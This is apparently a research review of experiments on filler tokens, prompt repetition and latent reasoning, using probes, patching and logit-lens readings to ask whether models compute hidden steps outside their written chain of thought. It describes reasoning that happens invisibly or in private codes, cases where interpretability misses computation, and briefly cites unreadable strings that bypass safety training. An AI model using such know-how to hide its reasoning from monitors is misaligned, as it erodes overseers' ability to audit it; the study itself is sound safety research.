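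In a separate test, Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% on multiplication when filler (the word "pause", repeated) came after the question, but only 73.4% when it came before, close to the baseline of 71.8%. We would expect this if the model uses the filler positions to work out the answer, because each position can only draw on the text up to that point. Brauer and colleagues found gains from filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, but also saw none when the filler came before the question. Telling Opus 4.5 what the filler was for made no difference.

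Filler also made Opus 4.5 better at following a simple hidden instruction that depended on the product it was calculating, without making its multiplication less accurate.

### Which filler, and after how many examples

If only the extra positions mattered, every filler of the same length should work about equally well. Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, digits of pi, US states, lorem ipsum and random tokens. With Opus 4.5, nearly all helped and none hurt performance. Random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication.

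The effect of filler depended much more on the task and the prompt for Qwen3-235B, an open model. None of the fillers helped it with nested arithmetic, where its accuracy without filler was only 11%, but all of them helped it count variables. On multiplication, the effect depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. At one of the filler lengths tested, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler lowered accuracy with no examples, and all 17 raised it with ten.

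The ranking of the fillers also tended to reverse when examples were added. Random numbers and digits of pi were among the most harmful fillers without examples and among the most helpful with five or ten, while the fillers that did best without examples tended to do worst with them. The authors take this as a sign that a filler's effect depends on how the model attends to it in context. The harm without examples is large enough to matter, but the ranking with ten examples is less informative because the kinds of filler typically differed by only about a point.

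A simpler explanation for some of these effects is that odd text changes the kind of reply a model gives. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines for this comparison. With ten examples and no filler, it got 90.6% of multiplications right. After a list of animals it got none right, and after Fibonacci numbers it got 92.1%. The model could still multiply, but the animals made it abandon the short answer format and write at great length. Filler that was only a quarter animals had the same effect. If filler can lower a score by changing the format of the reply, it could also raise one by making the format more reliable.

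### What the filler changes inside Qwen3-235B

The researchers compared two fillers on variable counting to look for the source of the gain. Animal names helped Qwen3-235B a lot, and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

Filler made of 50 tokens of animals followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animals alone, but the opposite order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. So the early part of the filler seems to matter more than the late part.

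Next they used activation patching, which means copying internal states from one run of a model into another. They saved the residual stream at the filler positions in a run with animals, then overwrote the same positions at a chosen layer in a run with Fibonacci numbers. Their measure is the share of the accuracy gap that this closes:

recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

They tried every tenth layer. Recovery stayed between 0.93 and 1.14 up to layer 30, then fell steadily to 0.40 at layer 60, and was slightly below zero from layer 70 on.

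The recovery near 1 at layer 0 is weak evidence for the paper's inference that the benefit arises in the early layers. Overwriting the states at that layer is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers in the prompt with animals, so we should see this recovery whatever the filler does. The fall in recovery after layer 30 is more informative. A patch at layer 70 comes too late to help, which suggests that later positions get useful information from the filler mostly between layers 30 and 70. Patching a single filler position had no useful effect.

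The third test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states. The probe had to pick the correct answer from the average state across the filler, where chance accuracy was 20%. At layer 75, its accuracy was 70.0% with animal names as filler, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, and 56.0% with no filler. The states at the animal names therefore held more information about the answer, but as the authors say, this doesn't show that the model used it.

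An experiment on multiplication complicates the earlier results, which seemed to show the model using filler to work on the question. With no examples in the prompt, adding a count as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers stopped the filler from attending to any earlier text, accuracy was still 60.7%. Under this block, the filler positions have the same internal states whatever the question is, so they cannot contain any work on it.

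The same thing happened in a second set of runs, where the baseline was 41.8% for reasons the paper doesn't explain. Filler raised accuracy to 47.2%, and filler that could not attend to the question raised it to 48.8%. The paper emphasizes the result for prompts without examples, but the same pattern appeared with ten examples. Random numbers raised accuracy from 64.3% to 66.4%, and to 68.4% when the researchers blocked them from attending to all earlier text.

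The paper suggests that filler may help in these cases by shifting the position of the answer or by changing how later tokens spread their attention. These gains are small and come from one model on one task, and filler may work differently on variable counting. The larger gains in Claude Opus 4.5 could still come from work on the question, but outsiders can't test this by blocking attention because the model's weights are private. The blocking results do show that better answers after filler are not, by themselves, evidence of hidden reasoning at the filler.

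### Filler compared with repeating the question

Some of the same effects appeared earlier in Greenblatt (2025), *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Greenblatt used nested arithmetic and 907 fairly easy competition problems, again with ten solved examples and no written reasoning. In one of the competition problems, police want to handcuff the eight tentacles of an octopus in pairs, and the question is how many ways there are to do it (105). Besides filler, Greenblatt tried repeating the whole problem. These are the percentages of competition problems solved:

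| Model | Neither | Count to 300 | Problem given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |

Of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested with filler, eight improved significantly on the competition problems and five on arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro improved on the competition problems but fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic, a drop so large that it may be another case of disrupted output. Repeating the problem helped more models than filler did, although the strongest models gained about as much from filler as from repeats.

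When a reader asked whether the prompt, rather than the filler, might be improving the model's performance, Greenblatt tested some variations on Opus 4.5. When the prompt promised filler but didn't include it, the model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt without filler. When the prompt included filler but called it "distractor tokens", the model scored 51.1%, the same as with the usual wording. For this model, the improvement depended on the tokens being there, and hardly on what the prompt called them. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as counting.

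To compare models of different ability, Greenblatt converts scores into a time horizon, the length of problem that a model gets right half the time. Length means how many minutes a typical qualifier for the AIME competition would need. Opus 4.5 estimated these times, so they are rough. Given each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes. Repeats lengthened the horizon by about 0.4 doublings in models able to use them:

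new horizon = old horizon × 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3 × old horizon

The gain from filler rises more gradually with a model's ability and levels off at about the same size. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, and filler improved its score by about an eighth as much as reasoning did.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found no benefit from filler in a Google study, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They gave seven models each prompt twice and asked them not to reason. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly hurt it in none, by a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). When they replaced the second copy with enough periods to keep the total length the same, performance did not improve.

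Repeating a prompt lets the model process its contents again after reading the question, which adding periods can't do. When a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the model processes the names before it reaches the question. In a second copy, the names come after the question, so the model can use the question when processing them. On this test, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Gains on multiple-choice tests were also larger when the options came before the question, as this explanation predicts.

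The negative result for periods conflicts less with the other two studies than it seems to. Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025, and Greenblatt also tested three of their models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3) with filler and found little or no gain. Many of Leviathan and colleagues' tests depend on knowledge or on finding something in a list, while the clearest gains from filler are in arithmetic. They also told the models to ignore the periods and didn't show them solved examples with periods in the same place. Greenblatt's variations suggest that the wording of the prompt matters little, at least for Opus 4.5, but the Qwen3-235B results suggest that the examples could matter a lot.

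Even repetition doesn't help every model. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a set of school test questions in 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model that was not using reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku.

It is unclear how far the gains from filler extend beyond arithmetic. Many of Greenblatt's competition problems would be hard for a person for other reasons, but a model might fail them because of the arithmetic. Greenblatt says the results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic.

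### Training a model to use filler

No one is known to have trained Claude Opus 4.5 to use filler, so its ability to do so may be a by-product of ordinary training. Attempts to teach models this skill have had mixed success.

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a new "pause" token to models with 130 million and one billion parameters. During pretraining, they inserted pauses at random positions, making up a tenth of each text, and did not train the models to predict them. When they later fine-tuned the models on particular tasks, they placed 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer.

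The billion-parameter model with pauses did better than an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points, on questions about a supplied passage, while the score on school arithmetic problems rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. The researchers reported the better of two pause lengths for each task, which makes the results look slightly better. When they introduced pauses only in the later training, the model improved on fewer tasks and by less, and its arithmetic got worse. A model that had pauses in its main training but none afterwards clearly improved on only two tasks, so most of the benefit came from having pauses when answering.

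When Baherwani and colleagues let Qwen3-235B choose its own filler during reinforcement learning on multiplication, it settled within about 30 training steps on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). Its multiplication accuracy without examples or filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, but filler no longer helped it. In a test of 10,000 answers, the trained model scored 73.2% with no filler, 73.6% when the researchers inserted random numbers and 73.3% when it wrote them itself.

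They also fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler that Opus 4.5 had written, followed by answers. The model again got better at the task, but it did just as well without the filler. They argue that whatever makes filler useful to Opus 4.5 happens in its internal states, so another model can't learn it by copying the tokens. This seems right, because an example with a count and an answer shows the model what to write but not what to compute while writing it.

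### Teaching the positions what to hold

Two methods from 2026 deal with this problem by using written reasoning during training and taking it away later.

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The method adds 64 new tokens, which have no meaning at first, to a model's vocabulary and lets the model write up to 128 of them before its response. The training has two parts.

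The first part is a warm-up of three rounds. Each round first trains the model on sequences that contain a question, a written chain of thought, some of the new tokens and the answer, in that order. The new tokens can attend to the written reasoning, but the answer can attend only to the question and the new tokens, so the reasoning can affect the answer only through the states at the new tokens. The round ends with training on sequences without the written reasoning, where the model chooses the new tokens from the question alone. In the second part, reinforcement learning rewards sequences that lead to responses another language model judges to be good.

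These are the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The token counts include the response.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Answers without reasoning | 85.8% | 394 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought, warm-up only | 88.0% | 173 |
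| Abstract Chain-of-Thought, both parts | 90.8% | 144 |

The model came within two points of written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens. It also beat pause tokens, but that is less impressive because Ramji and colleagues introduced the pauses only in later training, which Goyal and colleagues had already found to work poorly. On AIME problems, the method again nearly matched written reasoning, scoring 24.4% against 25.6%. But the model wrote 3,438 tokens on average for these problems, and at most 128 of them could be abstract. The rest was ordinary text in the response, where the model could reason in words.

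The model chooses the new tokens for each question, so they are not strictly filler. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8% when Ramji and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and to 84.6% when they cut the sequence off after 32 tokens. The answers therefore depend on the trace. The trace is closer to a private code, like the Catalan program that adds ten to every number, than to a row of dots.

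The memory blocks in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) are true filler because they are the same for every question. Each block has four special tokens, two of which only mark where it begins and ends. The finished model gets eight blocks before it answers.

They trained small models on about 386,000 school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. In the first stage, a problem with five steps comes with five blocks. After each block, the model predicts the next written step using the question and the blocks so far, but none of the earlier steps. To predict the third step, it must therefore have computed the first two internally. In the second stage, there are no written steps, and the model has to give the final answer after each of the eight blocks.

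The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Direct answer | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

Because the blocks are fixed, the model can process them all at once. The 1B model began its answer after 16 milliseconds, as fast as when it answered directly, compared with 420 milliseconds when it reasoned in words. Models trained only on the second stage levelled off at a much lower accuracy. Pfau and colleagues' small models likewise learned to use dots only when half their training examples had the sums written out.

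Aichberger and Hochreiter say that memory blocks match or exceed written reasoning. By the answer after the last block, which is the one a user would get, they fell short in all three models. The claim relies on counting a problem as solved if the answer after any of the eight blocks is right, and even then the largest model scored 57.3%, well below 66.9%. (A classifier trained on the model's internal states can recover much of this extra accuracy by choosing among the eight answers.)

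It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the blocks. The models that answered directly had trained only on questions and answers, while the models with blocks had also trained on the worked steps. Su and colleagues found with maze models that training on traces can help a great deal even when the model writes none. In the 1B model, accuracy stayed at about 43% across a wide range of block numbers and sizes, so adding more positions did little. The paper doesn't include a model trained on the same steps but tested without blocks, which would show how much the blocks themselves contribute.

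## What happens inside a model at meaningless tokens, and can it be read?

A higher score after a row of dots doesn't show what the model did at the dots. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results of the calculation in the hidden states at the dots in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When they copied these states from one problem into another in DeepSeek, the answer to the second problem moved towards the answer to the first. They could also recover many of the intermediate results from the hidden states alone. They tested only short problems whose intermediate results are easy to name, such as a number or a city.

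### Four tasks with a hidden step

Each task needs at least one result that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The prompt gives five solved examples with filler in them, then a new question, the filler and the word "Answer:". These are the percentages of correct answers without and with filler:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | Not reported |
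| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Equations | See below | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

In one of the equation problems, bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and ignore several other variables. (Kimi K2 had slightly easier equations.)

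Filler helped DeepSeek far less on questions involving two facts than on equations. When the filler was a count, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, but the net gain was small, so many others must have gone from right to wrong. The net gain is still very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0005).

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the one-fact task, while scrambled versions scored about ten points lower. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on letters and did not improve on addition.

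Brauer and colleagues found that filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in words, when they suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy on equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it wrote a count to 25 as filler. It reasoned in words in only 1% of attempts, so hidden words are a less likely explanation for the gain than they were for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which it wrote the filler correctly.

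### From tungsten and carbon to 80

Tungsten's atomic number is 74 and carbon's is 6, so the answer to the two-fact question is 80. The published readings are averages over hundreds of similar questions. Here, 74, 6 and 80 stand for the first fact, the second fact and their sum.

Brauer and colleagues first measured where attention goes. In DeepSeek without filler, the answer position gives at most 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, that falls to 3–4%, and the filler gets 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. In both cases, most of the remaining attention goes to the instructions and solved examples. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots. Much of the information that passes directly from the question to the answer without filler can therefore pass through the dots instead, although attention weights don't show what that information is.

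To see what the dots hold, the researchers used the logit lens. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last layer, converting it straight into a probability for each token. They considered only number tokens and recorded how often the most likely one was exactly the first fact, the second fact or the sum. These are the best places to read each value in DeepSeek, with ten dots and 244 questions that it answered correctly:

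| Value | Best place to read it | How often the top number matches |
|---|---|---|
| First fact (74) | The label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact (6) | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (80) | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact is also readable at the first few dots, and the second at later ones. Without filler, the sum is still easy to read at the answer position, but the two facts are harder to read there and are not separated by position.

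When DeepSeek gets the answer wrong, both facts are usually still readable and the sum is missing. This is almost bound to happen at the answer position, where the states in the last layers are about to produce a different number, so the readings from the filler positions are more informative. At those positions, the correct sum was among the two highest-scoring numbers for 21.7% of correct answers but only 2.0% of wrong ones. Both facts took the top two places for 34.0% of correct answers and 55.4% of wrong ones. Brauer and colleagues suggest that the facts score higher after a failure because the sum isn't competing with them. So DeepSeek seems to have found 74 and 6 and failed to add them. With capital cities, the city itself was harder to find when the answer was wrong, and was sometimes the missing piece.

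### Moving the dots' states to another problem

The logit lens can show that a number is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, Brauer and colleagues transplanted part of the key-value cache from one problem to another.

Suppose the first problem is the atomic number of tungsten plus 93, which is 167, and the second is Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128. The researchers run DeepSeek on both problems. In the second run, they replace the keys and values at the filler positions, in every layer, with those from the first run, then let the model answer. The question is still about Mozart, and the states at the question's words are unchanged.

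A shift towards 167 shows that the answer depends on something specific to the tungsten problem in the states at the dots. If the dots helped only by moving the answer to a later position or giving the model extra positions to attend to, the transplant should make no difference, because both problems have the same dots in the same places. If the transplant merely disrupted the model, the answer might change, but not towards 167 in particular.

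This is what the researchers found. The table shows where the first problem's answer ranks among all the tokens that the model could write next, before and after the transplant:

| Task | Dots | Rank of the other problem's answer | Model gives that answer outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 100 | 96 → 11 | 13% |
| Equations | 100 | 236 → 15 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, first one different | 50 | 88 → 18 | 7.4% |
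| Two facts, second one different | 50 | 90 → about 32 | 2.8% |

The dots clearly influence the answer, but they don't determine it alone. The transplant rarely makes the model give the other problem's answer. With equations, it changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs, but usually to a number that was right for neither problem. The model still has access to its own question, which may conflict with the transplanted information.

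The two-fact pairs shared one element, as in iron plus carbon and tungsten plus carbon, so the researchers could test each fact separately. The runs with 50 dots had 53 filler positions, including the label, and the lens could read the first fact reasonably often at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 positions raised the other answer by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler. Transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12 places and never produced a complete swap. For the second fact, transplanting the 16 positions where the lens could read it gave 85% of the full effect, so the readable positions accounted for most of the effect for both facts.

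A transplant moves everything stored at a position, which could include the name "tungsten" as well as the number 74, so it can't show by itself that the model had already looked up the number. The equations are better evidence for computation at the dots, because the starting value was hard to read there, while the values computed from it were easy to read.

A model can use the dots without benefiting much from them. DeepSeek gained only three points on two-fact questions although both facts were readable in the filler, so it may have done some work at the dots that it would otherwise have done at the answer position. Filler can also help when the model isn't using it to work on the question, since *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports a gain on multiplication that remained when the filler could not attend to the question. Brauer and colleagues do not report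 that test for their own tasks.

### Recovering the steps without knowing them

In the readings so far, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. They also built a procedure that guesses the hidden step from the hidden states.

It first records the residual stream at every layer and filler position. It then applies the logit lens to the second half of the layers, where the readings are more reliable, and subtracts each token's average probability over all the problems. This removes tokens that are likely whatever the question is, such as words from the prompt's format. Next, it adds up the remainders for each token t over all these layers and positions:

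score(t) = Σ [P(t | this problem) − average P(t)]

The 50 highest-scoring tokens go to a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which guesses what the first model was working on. The judge doesn't receive the question or the answer, although its instructions for the two-fact task mention that there are two numbers.

One published list begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune". The tokens "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ" appear a little further down. The question was presumably about neptunium (atomic number 93) and boron (atomic number 5). These add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, which may be why "Californ" appears.

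The next table shows how often the procedure recovered the hidden step when the model had answered correctly. The step counted as recovered if it was among the two highest-scoring numbers (words, for the letter task) or, in the runs with a judge, among the judge's first two guesses. For two facts, both numbers had to be among those two.

| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
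| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The judge makes the largest difference for two facts in DeepSeek, so Brauer and colleagues checked where that improvement comes from. When they gave Sonnet the list from a different problem, its success rate fell to zero, so it wasn't guessing from the type of task. The rate fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as with no judge, when they removed everything except the numbers. It fell to 39.2% when they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. For Kimi K2, the rate fell from 90.0% to 73.1% with only the numbers and to 28.2% with the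 correct numbers replaced.

In 39.2% of the DeepSeek cases, the judge, Sonnet, named both numbers after the researchers had removed them from the list, so Brauer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the judge only chooses among the listed candidates. Sonnet probably recognised the elements and supplied their atomic numbers itself. The question already contains the elements' names, so finding them at the dots doesn't show that DeepSeek had looked up the numbers. Better evidence comes from the figures without a judge, where both numbers were in the top two in 35.2% of cases and in the top ten in 76.5%. The element questions in the letter task avoid this problem because they give an atomic number and the model has to find the name.

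The equations have nonsense variable names and random numbers, so the judge has nothing to add. Here the numbers from the earlier equation problem illustrate each step, and the percentages show how often DeepSeek's filler positions had that step among the five highest-scoring numbers:

| Step | Example | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, given in the question | 50 | 22% |
| First product | 100 | 42% |
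| Value of the variable asked about | 79 | 95% |
| Second product | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

The computed values are much easier to find than those in the first row. If the dots mainly repeated the question, the first row should be among the highest. When the value of the variable wasn't the highest-scoring number, the second product usually was.

The procedure needs no training and no correct answers, but subtracting the average requires many similar problems. When the filler was ten dots, the subtraction raised Sonnet's success rate on two facts in DeepSeek from 73.8% to 82.4%. But it can remove useful information when the filler is a count, because numbers used in the calculation may also be in the average.

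### Compared with written reasoning

Brauer and colleagues also gave DeepSeek 500 equation problems in three forms: with no filler, with 25 dots, and with the steps written out.

With no filler, the values all appear at the answer position, with the earlier steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, they appear in the same layer order but are spread along the row of dots. With written reasoning, each value becomes readable just before the model writes it. In the example, 79 would appear just before the token "79" and 158 just before "158".

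The dots therefore look more like extra room for the model's usual silent calculation than like a written derivation with the words removed. This fits the theory that filler lets a model do more work in parallel but adds hardly any sequential steps. The comparison is visual and covers only one task, though, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves that the model uses different algorithms in the two cases.

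Finding a representation of 79 just before the model writes "79" is also limited evidence that written steps are faithful. A model has to represent a token before writing it, so we would expect this result however the model had worked out the number.

A model's hidden states at written tokens may contain more information than the tokens themselves. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied the hidden states at single tokens of a written solution into a run where the model was answering the same question directly. The model could then answer correctly even when the written solution was wrong. States from verbs and names produced correct reasoning more often than states from mathematical tokens. In some of these runs, the model seems to have gone on to reason in words, so the copied state may have helped partly by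 prompting that reasoning rather than by supplying a stored solution.

### Hidden steps elsewhere

Other researchers have also read hidden steps at tokens that don't show them. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), an early example, applied the logit lens to a small transformer trained to solve 3SUM with filler tokens and recovered the missing steps from tokens ranked below the most likely one.

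Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report a closer parallel to swapped traces in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" in lower layers to "nine" and then "seven" in higher ones, before switching to the rest of the word. Target words like these almost never appeared without an instruction to do the mental task. The model was doing the calculation while writing about something else, but the experiment didn't test whether this helped it answer a question.

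They used a refinement of the logit lens, which they call the Jacobian lens. Leaving out a normalising step, the two compare like this:

logit lens: token scores = W h

Jacobian lens: token scores = W J h

Here h is the residual stream at a middle layer, and W is the model's conversion from its last layer to tokens. J is the average effect of a small change at the middle layer on the last layer, at the same or later positions. The logit lens assumes that information has the same format in every layer, and J corrects for changes in format. Brauer and colleagues tried this lens on DeepSeek and found that it read each fact and the sum best in the same places as the logit lens did, with accuracy within two points.

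Gurnee and colleagues also changed the hidden steps. When Claude had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider". Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. That rate is much higher than for Brauer and colleagues' transplants, but Gurnee and colleagues made the swaps at every position, including those in the question.

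Latent reasoning models feed vectors back into themselves in place of written words. *CODI* (2025) trains such a model alongside one that writes its reasoning, and reports that intermediate results appear at some vectors, with seemingly meaningless vectors in between. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with causal experiments in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The model stored 8 (3 + 5) in the third vector and 16 (8 × 2) in the fifth. Replacing a stored value with the same value from other problems left accuracy unchanged, but replacing it with a different value lowered it. Changing the second value occasionally produced the answer that the new value implied, though much more often than using a random vector did.

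*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) searched the vectors of four small models for complete solutions to a larger set of arithmetic problems. The search found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly and 24% to 36% of those they answered incorrectly. When it looked for solutions borrowed from other problems, it found them only 2% to 8% of the time. The search could also use numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the success rate for three of the models fell to between 8% and 17%, because these models mostly stored results and not the numbers that went into them.

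These results agree with the DeepSeek findings, but the models had learned from written solutions to the same kind of problem, which may be why their hidden steps are so recognisable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that, on two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without any latent vectors. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* reports 96.6% accuracy for one such model without them. A readable vector may therefore contribute nothing to the answer, and the transplants matter because they test whether it does.

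Reading a model's internals can also work when the visible text is scrambled. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then used the logit lens to look for the English words inside the model. This is an easier case than dots because the cipher text still contains the content of the reasoning.

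### What these methods can miss

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose hidden steps are numbers or names so they could check the readings against known answers. A plan, an intention or a rough weighing of probabilities may not correspond to any single token. The tasks also gave no reason for concealment, and nobody had trained the models to make their internal states hard to read.

Most of the internal analyses used compressed versions of the models, with most parameters stored in four bits each. When the researchers repeated the two-fact analysis on DeepSeek's original 8-bit version, both facts were among the top ten numbers in 63.6% of cases, compared with 63.1% in the compressed version. They haven't repeated every analysis at higher precision. The method also requires every hidden state at the filler, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT, which limits its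 use in auditing.

Even with full access to a model's internals, a reading can miss a computation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

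## Why might unrelated tokens help, and what does that show about faithfulness?

The transplants showed that DeepSeek V3's answers depend on what it stores at the dots. But that doesn't explain why a search of the wrong maze helps a small model, or why filler helps Qwen3-235B even when the filler can't attend to the question. At least five explanations are possible, and different ones may apply to different experiments. None of them makes an unrelated trace faithful, but how much these results should lower our trust in ordinary traces is a separate question.

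### Extra positions for parallel work

If unrelated tokens help by giving a model more positions at which to compute, those positions must have access to the question, the wording of the filler should hardly matter, and the gains should be largest on problems that split into independent parts. Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM models fit this explanation well, and London and Kanade proved that extra positions can add computing power. But the iGSM models that wrote swapped traces did slightly worse than a model with no trace, even though they also had extra positions.

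The wording of the filler also mattered more in some prompts than in others. In one comparison in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the prompt included ten solved examples, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between kinds of filler. With the same amount of filler but no examples, accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The number of extra positions therefore can't explain the results by itself.

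Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether length helps in ordinary reasoning. They sampled many solutions to each question from 25 models, then paired a short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions to competition problems were half a point less accurate on average. A group of DeepSeek models gained about two points from length. Wang and Reid also had the extra text labelled without revealing which solutions were right. Restatement was no more common where the longer solution did better, but checking was more common, in both the DeepSeek models and the independent ones.

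They also rewrote solutions in concise and wordy versions, hid every number, and had a model give the answer. The model did better with the wordy version, but filler of the same length gave none of that benefit. So extra positions don't explain why wordy reasoning helps these models. The result is weaker evidence about filler after a bare question, because a model that has a whole solution to read may already have all the positions it can use. Also, three of the four models were fairly small Qwen models, which may not be able to use filler at all.

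### A consistent format, or more practice

Stechly and colleagues favour consistency in the training data as the explanation, which accounts for the dip in accuracy when they mixed correct and swapped traces. But it doesn't explain why swapped traces did so much better than no traces, because a training set of plans alone is also consistent.

Practice with the rules of the grid seems a better explanation for that gain. A swapped trace describes the wrong maze, but it still follows those rules. Each new cell is next to the one the search has just closed, and its cost from the start is one higher. A model that learns to predict thousands of such lines learns which cells are neighbours, which it needs to know to write any plan. A plan alone is much shorter, so the model gets less of this practice from it.

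If this is right, swapped traces should matter less to a model that has had plenty of other training. Three results fit that prediction. Qwen3-8B, which had learned from a huge amount of text before training on mazes, did no better with swapped traces than with plans alone. Swapped traces also didn't help the iGSM models, which trained on about a hundred times as many problems as the maze models. And Lehnert and colleagues found that maze models trained only on plans improve greatly with more data. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and these experiments differ in many other respects.

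### A learned addition to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues propose that intermediate tokens are prompt augmentations, meaning text that makes the model more likely to solve the task when added to the prompt. For a task T and an augmentation PA, they write:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(x) is what the model writes after x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. A suitable augmentation may differ from task to task and from model to model, so the problem is to learn a function that finds one:

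PA = f(T, LLM)

A reasoning model learns this function as part of itself and writes the augmentation before its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the augmentation need not make sense to a person, citing attacks in which unreadable strings, odd capitalisation or shuffled words bypass a model's safety training.

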